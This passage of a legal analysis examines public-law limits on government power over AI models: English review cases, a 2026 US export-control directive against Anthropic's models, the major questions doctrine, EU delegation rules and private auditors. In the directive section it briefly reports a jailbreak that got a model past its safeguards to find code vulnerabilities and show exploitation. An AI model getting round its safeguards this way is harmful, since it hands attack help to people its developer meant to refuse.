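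The defendants here are private companies, so this is not judicial review. Federal standing rules do not bind state courts, but California requires a private claimant under this law to have lost money or property. Its Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter an unfair practice, provided it did not do so merely to bring a lawsuit. That is more generous than the federal rule, but the non-profits would still have to persuade a judge that developing a more powerful model is an unlawful or unfair business practice.

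## Legality: whether the body has the power it uses

A public body needs a legal power for what it does, and it must use that power for the purpose the legislature intended. Lawyers call this requirement legality. A decision can fail this requirement if the body exceeded its power, or if it kept to the statute's wording but pursued an aim the statute was not meant to serve.

The leading English case on whether a power has been used for its statutory purpose is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. Under the statute, a committee would investigate such a complaint if the minister told it to. He refused, partly because people would expect him to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords held that he could not use his discretion to frustrate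 the policy and objects of the Act, even though the Act appeared to leave the choice to him. The minister then sent the complaint to the committee, which upheld it, but he declined to follow its advice.

In the invented case, suppose the statute lets the institute refuse a certificate to a model that poses "a serious risk to public safety". The developer could argue that breaking into a simulated office network has nothing to do with public safety, but that would probably fail if the same skills work against hospitals or power companies. If internal emails showed that the institute refused the certificate to give a domestic rival time to catch up, however, an English court could quash the refusal even though the model succeeded in six of ten runs. Where a body has mixed motives, English judges generally ask whether the improper one materially influenced the decision.

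### The directive of 12 June 2026

The most important dispute so far about legal power over a released AI model arose from a letter the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic. The department contains an AI safety body, CAISI, but is not one itself.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

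Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

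Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco.

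Lutnick's order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The two sides described the jailbreak differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). Sacks also said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw (Tom's Hardware).

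Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how one vulnerability could be exploited, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but they are directly relevant to whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything new.

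The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

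On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users.

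### Testing the legal basis

No court ruled on the directive. To defend it against Legion's suit, the government would have had to show that:

1. the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter;
2. the conditions for doing so in the regulation or the statute it cited were met;
3. a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet receives an "export".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. BIS has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Earlier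 letters generally dealt with particular buyers or destinations, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

That breadth is hard to square with the regulation Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using the regulation to impose a worldwide requirement regardless of country or end use.

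The government could have answered that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in a third country or hide his location with a VPN. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. These risks are a reasonable argument for a rule that reaches beyond the listed countries, but the list would have no function if the mere possibility of diversion justified controls on everyone.

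Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The provision lists informing a person of a licence requirement as an example of such a control, which helps the government. But the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period.

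On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what authority it had bypassed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about a letter under § 744.22, but his argument is much less convincing for § 4817, because that statute sets out the process. Export controls are exempt from the APA, but the exemption does not remove this requirement, which comes from the export statute.

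### Whether using a model is an export

Even with both conditions met, the government's power applied only if there was an export. Sending software abroad counts as an export, and so does releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the second kind, a "deemed export", as an export to that person's own country. For example, an American laboratory may need a licence to show a visiting foreign engineer the plans for a controlled machine, even though nothing crosses a border.

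How hard this is to apply to AI depends on what the government is controlling. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Whom it affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them | BIS must treat the weights as controlled technology, although the Trump administration abandoned a rule that listed them |
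| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain them | BIS must identify the controlled items that the outputs help someone to develop or use |
| Access to the running model | All foreign users | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter appears to have covered all access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this went too far, because a customer sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

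Congress also seems to have assumed that remote use fell outside the law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. A bill that has not become law is weak evidence, though, because legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power an agency already has.

The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities in this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, then access gives away part of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, which a computer produces from programmers' source code and which people can hardly read. An engineer can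 sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, ordinary use of a model should not count as a release just because someone could, with much work, extract the technology.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could instead base its argument on the models' outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and an answer that explains how to build a cyber weapon might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he did not name the controlled items. The government would therefore have had to defend a ban on every answer, including help with spreadsheets, as the only way to stop a few dangerous ones.

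BIS had another rule available, 15 C.F.R. § 744.6, which does not depend on an export. It lets BIS restrict Americans from providing services that support military intelligence in listed countries. That rule would have been a better legal basis for cutting off a suspected Chinese front company, but it would not easily have applied to an ordinary customer in Canada.

Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt published software. This defence looks weak, because Anthropic published neither the weights nor the source code. It would also be hard to reconcile with the argument that customers never receive the model.

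The challengers had the better case on the central question of remote access. The government's position was strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights, and a judge might have upheld that part alone. Yet Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to work with Mythos 5 in his first round of concessions, before he restored ordinary customers' access to Fable 5. Legion might still have lost with the better reading of the regulation, because of the export exemption from ordinary review.

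### Security, retaliation or control of releases

American courts have no single equivalent of *Padfield*, but they can set aside a decision if the official's stated reason was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it, and the Supreme Court rejected his explanation as contrived.

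Critics make a related complaint about trade powers. President Trump placed a tariff on certain advanced AI chips under a statute that lets the president adjust imports to protect national security. A Lawfare article argues that his real aim was to raise revenue from chips that would later be re-exported.

Some observers suspected that the June directive was retaliation. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. But Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days of technical work. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and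 OpenAI agreed. A court would need stronger evidence than the timing to find retaliation.

There is better evidence that officials used export controls to supervise domestic releases. The commitments behind the 30 June letter included protocols for future models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer could argue that Congress granted these powers to control exports, not to compel developers to join a testing scheme. The government would reply that anyone in the world can use a publicly released model, so checks before release also prevent dangerous exports. That reply is plausible, but its logic would turn an export statute into a general licensing law for AI.

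R Street goes further and says the directive is the mandatory preclearance regime that the June order disclaimed. That is a fair political criticism, but the disclaimer left older statutory powers intact.

### How American courts read old statutes

For forty years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring companies challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, although the statute did not clearly say who should pay. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently. Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion, in which case the judge decides where that discretion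 ends.

*Loper Bright* would have weakened the government's position in June, because the judge would have decided independently whether the export statute covers remote use, and the agency's consistent view since 2009 was that it does not. But the detailed definition of "release" is in a regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a court defers to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered judgment. The court also does not defer to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people the agency regulates.

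Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used provision to push electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given it that power. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found a transformative power in an old statute after Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

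A compulsory licence for every frontier model would have several of these features. The models are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the older statutes do not mention them, and Congress has debated AI licensing without adopting it. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed statutes on subjects including defence production, exports, emergencies and consumer protection, and concluded that they could support parts of an oversight system but not a complete one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before an agency can approve or refuse releases.

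Some of the US government's legal powers over AI are more secure than others. President Biden's administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on training runs and safety tests. Critics questioned even this use, but Bullock and colleagues considered the critics' public arguments dubious because the Act grants broad powers to collect information. However, the power to require reports does not include the power to block a release. The Export Control Reform Act is a better foundation for restrictions because Congress passed it in 2018 specifically to cover emerging technologies, and the Commerce Department listed AI as a candidate that same year. It offers weaker support for restricting domestic use because it governs what foreigners receive.

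The main alternative is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency declared over a foreign threat. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the Act, but in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that it does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six relied partly on the major questions doctrine and the other three on ordinary interpretation, so there was no majority for using the doctrine in such cases. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

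An emergency order that cut off foreign users of an AI model could survive the ruling. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose, and the emergency statute never mentions them. But the statute expressly allows a president to block or prohibit certain transactions involving foreign interests, and existing sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services. The government's larger problem would be an exception for "informational materials", which Legion invoked in its complaint. An order that also required licences for American users would be much harder to defend.

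Congress could settle most of this by passing a statute like the one in the invented case. If the statute clearly forbade release without a certificate, the major questions doctrine would give the developer little help. The parties would then argue about the statute's limits, such as which models need a certificate and which dangers justify a refusal. Anthropic says it wants legislation of this general kind, and wrote in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

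### What a British department can do without a statute

The British AI Security Institute does not need a statute for most of its work. Government departments can hire staff, conduct research, publish findings and make contracts without specific permission from Parliament, provided they have the money and break no law. Some lawyers explain this on the basis that the Crown, the legal person behind central government, can do whatever a private person may. Judges have disagreed about how far the Crown can be treated like a private person, because a department has public duties and can exert far more pressure than an individual. Testing a model with the developer's consent is well within any version of the principle.

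A public body can compel a developer to give it access to a model only if the law gives it that power. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the King's messengers broke into the house of John Entick, a writer, and took his papers under a warrant from a secretary of state. The court found no statute or earlier decision that authorised such a warrant and held the messengers liable for trespass. Officials who entered a developer's data centre and copied a model without legal authority would also be liable.

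Ministers cannot fill a gap in statutory powers with the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining historic powers over matters such as treaties and the armed forces. In *BBC v Johns* (1965), the Court of Appeal refused to let the Crown widen the prerogative, and Lord Justice Diplock said it was 350 years and a civil war too late to do so. A new prerogative power to inspect software would face the same objection.

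The government has statutory powers over some AI companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block takeovers or attach conditions to them. AI is one of the sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals. A minister with real concerns about a buyer's access to a sensitive model could impose conditions on the sale. If the minister threatened to block a harmless deal unless the developer gave the institute an unrelated model to test, *Padfield* would provide a strong ground of challenge.

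The institute can also get access by contract. A department that buys an AI service could require the supplier to submit each new version for testing, and could sue for breach if the supplier refused. That would work only for developers that wanted the contract.

### Conferred and delegated powers in the European Union

The EU has only the powers that its member states gave it in the treaties, and the Commission has only those that the treaties and EU legislation give it. When the Commission restricts a general-purpose model, it must therefore act within Article 93 of the AI Act. It could not use that article against an AI system supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes such systems.

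The EU courts also review purpose, under the heading of misuse of powers. A provider must show, from objective and consistent evidence, that the Commission acted solely or mainly for an improper purpose. This is harder to meet than the English test of material influence. If the Commission demanded a model's source code partly to help European competitors, the provider would have to show that helping them was its main purpose.

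The law also limits who may exercise the power. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had handed a scheme for subsidising scrap metal to two private bodies, which set the levies that steel companies paid. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate clearly defined tasks under strict supervision, but not a wide discretion to make policy choices.

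The Court was more permissive in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). The EU had authorised one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Britain argued that this power gave ESMA the kind of discretion that *Meroni* prohibits. The Court disagreed, because ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects, only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately, and only temporarily. ESMA also had to consult other bodies and consider specified factors.

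These rulings do not prevent the AI Office from preparing decisions, since it is part of the Commission, but they matter more for outsiders. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The experts can run tests and report their findings, but the Commission must still decide whether the results justify a restriction. If it agreed in advance to withdraw any model that failed an outside laboratory's test, and let the laboratory choose the test and the pass mark, the laboratory would in effect be making the policy choice.

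The EU could create a separate AI agency with power to suspend models. The ESMA ruling suggests this power would be lawful if the legislation defined the danger, listed the factors the agency must consider and limited how long a suspension could last. Without those limits, a power to suspend any model the agency considered unsafe would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

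## Certification by private auditors

The *Meroni* ruling limits what a public authority may delegate to an outside body. Lawmakers can also give private firms a role directly, by requiring developers to hire an auditor or by attaching a legal benefit to the auditor's approval. The developer then usually chooses the firm and pays it under a contract. If the firm refuses a certificate, the developer's obvious remedy is to sue under that contract. The developer can seek judicial review only if the firm performs a public function.

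A private auditor's power depends on the legal effect of its certificate. If a statute forbids release without a certificate, a private firm's refusal to certify keeps the model off the market just as a public institute's would. If the certificate is only evidence that the developer took care, the developer can release the model without it and accept a weaker position in a later lawsuit. The auditors that six US companies agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord have even less legal weight, because no statute gives the accord force.

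### Four laws that use private auditors

| Law | Subject of the audit | Condition of release? | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Risks of an AI system or model | No, the scheme is voluntary | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Controls a company needs to comply with state law | No, the law regulates auditors | 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with its safety duties | No, but the yearly audit is compulsory | 1 January 2028 |
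| EU AI Act | Certain high-risk AI systems | Yes, where the procedure requires an outside body | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

California's governor signed both of the state's bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for that status and procedures for suspending or ending it by 1 January 2028. These organisations may charge developers market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

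Developers do not need such an audit to build, deploy or operate a model in California. If someone sues over harm caused by the model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could treat the audit as evidence of care and still hold the developer liable.

An early version of the bill would have given private certifiers far more power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that this version offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private organisation designated by the state's Attorney General had certified it. A refusal would have denied the developer that immunity, much as the finding in *Hawkes* denied the peat company protection from enforcement. Under the law as signed, a developer that is refused certification loses only a piece of evidence.

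The companion law creates a public registry of auditors, but the state does not endorse those it registers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who had a significant role in the audited subject at the company during the previous 12 months. They must also report what they could not examine, including gaps in their access to systems.

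Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York does. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with its duties to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models, but does not have to approve any particular model.

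An unfavourable audit does not stop a release. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the Attorney General may sue if the developer has broken its own framework. Penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the same caps apply to a developer that skips the audit. The only document the Act makes a condition of operating in Illinois, from 1 January 2027, is a disclosure statement about the company's identity, owners and contacts.

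In the EU, a private certificate can be a condition of sale. A "notified body" is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. Many providers of high-risk systems can assess their own systems. Among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, only biometric systems can require a notified body, and their providers can generally avoid one by fully applying official European standards, once these exist.

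AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms in its recitals that putting high-risk AI into a product does not automatically require a notified body's involvement. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI because standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

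The regulation also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment that a system under the AI Office's supervision needs before sale. This mainly concerns systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Because a refusal to certify would come from an EU institution, the provider could challenge it in the EU courts without having to show that a private firm performs a public function.

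Certificates under Article 44 of the AI Act last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for Annex III systems (European Commission, *Article 44*). If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline. The body must take account of proportionality and give reasons, and an appeal procedure against its decisions "shall be available" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 44*).

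The article does not specify who hears the appeal, whether the appeal covers the merits, or whether anyone except the provider may bring one. The Commission's 2021 draft would have let anyone with a legitimate interest in the decision appeal. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45* explains that notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, so a provider cannot easily avoid an uncertain appeal by quietly trying another certifier.

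### When English courts review a private body

The Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers in the City of London for decades without statutory powers. In *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1986), a bidder for a printing company complained that the Panel had wrongly cleared a rival of breaking the takeover code. The Court of Appeal rejected the complaint but held that it could review the Panel's decisions. The judges considered what the Panel did as well as where its power came from. The government had chosen to leave takeovers to the Panel, and public authorities used their own powers to support its rulings, so a company could not realistically opt out.

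*Datafin* does not cover every powerful private body. In *R v Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* (1992), a racehorse owner sought judicial review of his horse's disqualification by the club, which ran British racing. The Court of Appeal refused because he had agreed to the club's rules by contract and the club was not part of a system of government regulation. An auditor whose authority comes only from its contract with a developer would be hard to challenge by judicial review for the same reasons.

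*Holmcroft Properties v KPMG* (2018) is closer to AI auditing. Barclays had agreed with the financial regulator to compensate small businesses to which it had mis-sold interest-rate products. With the regulator's approval, it appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the scheme independently. Barclays could not make a customer an offer until KPMG had accepted it as fair and reasonable. Holmcroft, one of those customers, argued that KPMG had approved an inadequate offer by an unfair procedure.

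The Court of Appeal held that KPMG was not open to judicial review, even though it had an effective veto over every offer and was helping to achieve the regulator's aims. The firm took its powers from a contract, the bank had joined the scheme voluntarily, and customers who disliked an offer could still sue the bank. The ruling is a serious obstacle to judicial review in England of an auditor hired under a voluntary AI accord, even if a regulator helped to design the accord.

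A compulsory scheme would be different. Suppose that, in the invented case, Parliament let approved private firms issue the certificate a model needs before release. Statute would then make the firm's refusal binding on the developer, who could not opt out. *R (A) v Partnerships in Care* (2002) supports review in such a case. The High Court held that it could review a private psychiatric hospital's decision about the care available on a ward, partly because legislation placed duties directly on the hospital and the patients had no choice about being there.

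The firm could reply that it only sells an expert opinion and that the developer is free to ask a competitor. That argument would carry some weight if several firms were approved, but very little if only one was. A court might also prefer to let the developer challenge the public authority that approved the firm.

Even without judicial review, English private law offers some protection. In *Nagle v Feilden* (1966), the Jockey Club had refused to license Florence Nagle as a racehorse trainer because she was a woman. She had no contract with the club, but the Court of Appeal allowed her claim to go ahead because a body that controls access to a trade arguably may not exclude people arbitrarily. A developer could use this argument against a dominant auditor whose approval every large customer demanded. The developer would have to show that the auditor's refusal was close to arbitrary, and a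 disputed test result would rarely be enough.

### Private power under the US Constitution

The APA applies to federal agencies, so a developer cannot normally use it against a private auditor, but it can challenge the statute that gives the auditor power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree maximum working hours for the whole industry, including producers who had not agreed. The Court objected especially to Congress giving regulatory power to private parties whose interests could conflict with those of the businesses they regulated.

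Congress may still have private bodies assist a public agency. After *Carter Coal*, it passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld the law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

The most recent ruling is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the companies' contributions. The challengers argued that the FCC had handed a taxing power to the non-profit. The Court rejected this by six votes to three because the non-profit gave advice while the FCC kept the power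 to decide.

A federal law could probably let private laboratories test frontier models and recommend a result, provided an agency could reject the recommendation. A law that let a private laboratory set the pass mark and refuse release on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, particularly if a competing developer owned or controlled the laboratory. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, if the agency set a precise standard and the laboratory only measured a model against it, the government could argue that the laboratory was finding a fact rather than making policy.

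The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies to California and Illinois, although the rules on how Congress may delegate its power do not apply to them directly. In *Washington ex rel. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle ordinance that allowed a home for the elderly poor only if the owners of most of the surrounding land consented. The neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons, and no official could overrule them. Neither state's AI law gives an auditor a comparable veto, so a challenge on this ground is unlikely to succeed. The immunity proposed in SB 813, since abandoned, would have raised a harder question, because private certifiers would have decided which developers the courts could hold liable.

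### Certificate, accreditation and reliance

A developer that objects to a private audit can challenge the certificate, the auditor's accreditation, or a regulator's decision to rely on the auditor's findings. These challenges have different defendants and often go to different courts.

A dispute about the certificate is between the developer and the auditor. In the two American states it would normally be a contract claim, for example that the auditor ignored the agreed method or misread the test logs. A judge in a contract case may order compensation but will rarely order an auditor to sign an opinion it does not hold. A provider disputing the decision of an EU notified body would start with the appeal under Article 44.

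Accreditation of an auditor is a public decision, so a court can usually review it, and the auditor is the natural claimant. Before removing a firm from the California registry, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem or contest the removal. In Europe, the member state normally withdraws a notified body's status, but under Article 37 of the AI Act the Commission can do so if the state fails to act. A firm could challenge the state's decision in the national courts and the Commission's in the General Court.

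Illinois has no accreditation scheme. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but creates no list of approved firms. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few candidates will qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. A developer may not learn that its auditor was unqualified until the Attorney General claims that the audit did not count.

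Losing an auditor can also harm developers that have done nothing wrong. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, when a notified body closes, its certificates may remain valid for nine months, provided another body takes responsibility for the systems concerned. A provider that cannot find a replacement has a strong interest in any dispute over a notified body's status, but it might lack standing to challenge a decision addressed to someone else.

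A developer's best option is often to challenge a regulator's reliance on an audit, because the regulator is a public body and its decision has legal effects. If a private laboratory had run the ten tests in the invented case, the developer could challenge the institute's refusal instead of the laboratory. It could argue that the simulated network was badly configured and that the institute failed to check, or that the institute adopted the laboratory's view without exercising its own judgment. *Holmcroft* would not block this claim, because the court would be reviewing the institute. In Illinois the developer could dispute the auditor's findings without starting a case, because the Attorney General has to prove a violation in court before collecting a penalty.

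### What a certifier owes the public

People harmed by a certified product may also want to sue the certifier. The leading European case is *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15, 2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received breast implants that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had made from industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system and inspected the company several times, always with advance notice. After having the implants removed, Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had examined delivery notes and invoices.

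The Court of Justice held that the medical devices directive then in force did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, a notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court accepted that the directive aimed to protect patients, but held that this did not by itself entitle them to compensation from a negligent notified body, and left that question to national law.

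National courts have reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in another implant case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients. French courts have held TÜV liable to victims of the same fraud. Whether a certifier is liable may therefore depend on where the victim sues and what the certifier knew.

The AI Act gives notified bodies much the same role as the directive did in *Schmitt*. They must periodically audit a certified provider's quality system and may run further tests on its AI systems. By analogy with *Schmitt*, a notified body that did nothing about credible reports that a certified facial recognition system was misidentifying people would probably breach its duties. Someone wrongly arrested because of the system would still need a rule of national law that allowed a claim for damages. If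 the provider had deceived the notified body and there had been no warning signs, even a breach would be hard to prove.

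## Fettering of discretion: thresholds, policies and promises

When a statute lets an institute decide whether to certify a model, the institute has to make that decision itself, even if a private auditor supplies the evidence. A body fetters its discretion when it gives up a choice that the law requires it to make. It might do this by applying a rule so rigidly that no argument could change the outcome, deferring completely to someone else, or promising in advance not to use its power. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a legal guide from Hong Kong that draws on English authority, explains that blanket policies are objectionable because they settle the outcome whatever the facts, so the official never really decides the case.

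Public bodies may still have policies, and a body that tests many models will need one. The difficulty is telling a firm policy from an unlawful rule.

### Rules and exceptions

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act allowed the Board of Trade to make grants towards new industrial plant. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders at about £20 each, but the Board had a rule against paying grants on items costing under £25. If all the cylinders qualified under the Act, the rule cost the company at least £800,000 at the standard grant rate of 20%.

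Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. A ministry that has handled many similar applications will almost certainly develop a very precise policy, which it may apply if it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It need not hold an oral hearing. The Board's officials had carefully considered everything British Oxygen told them, so the company lost on this point.

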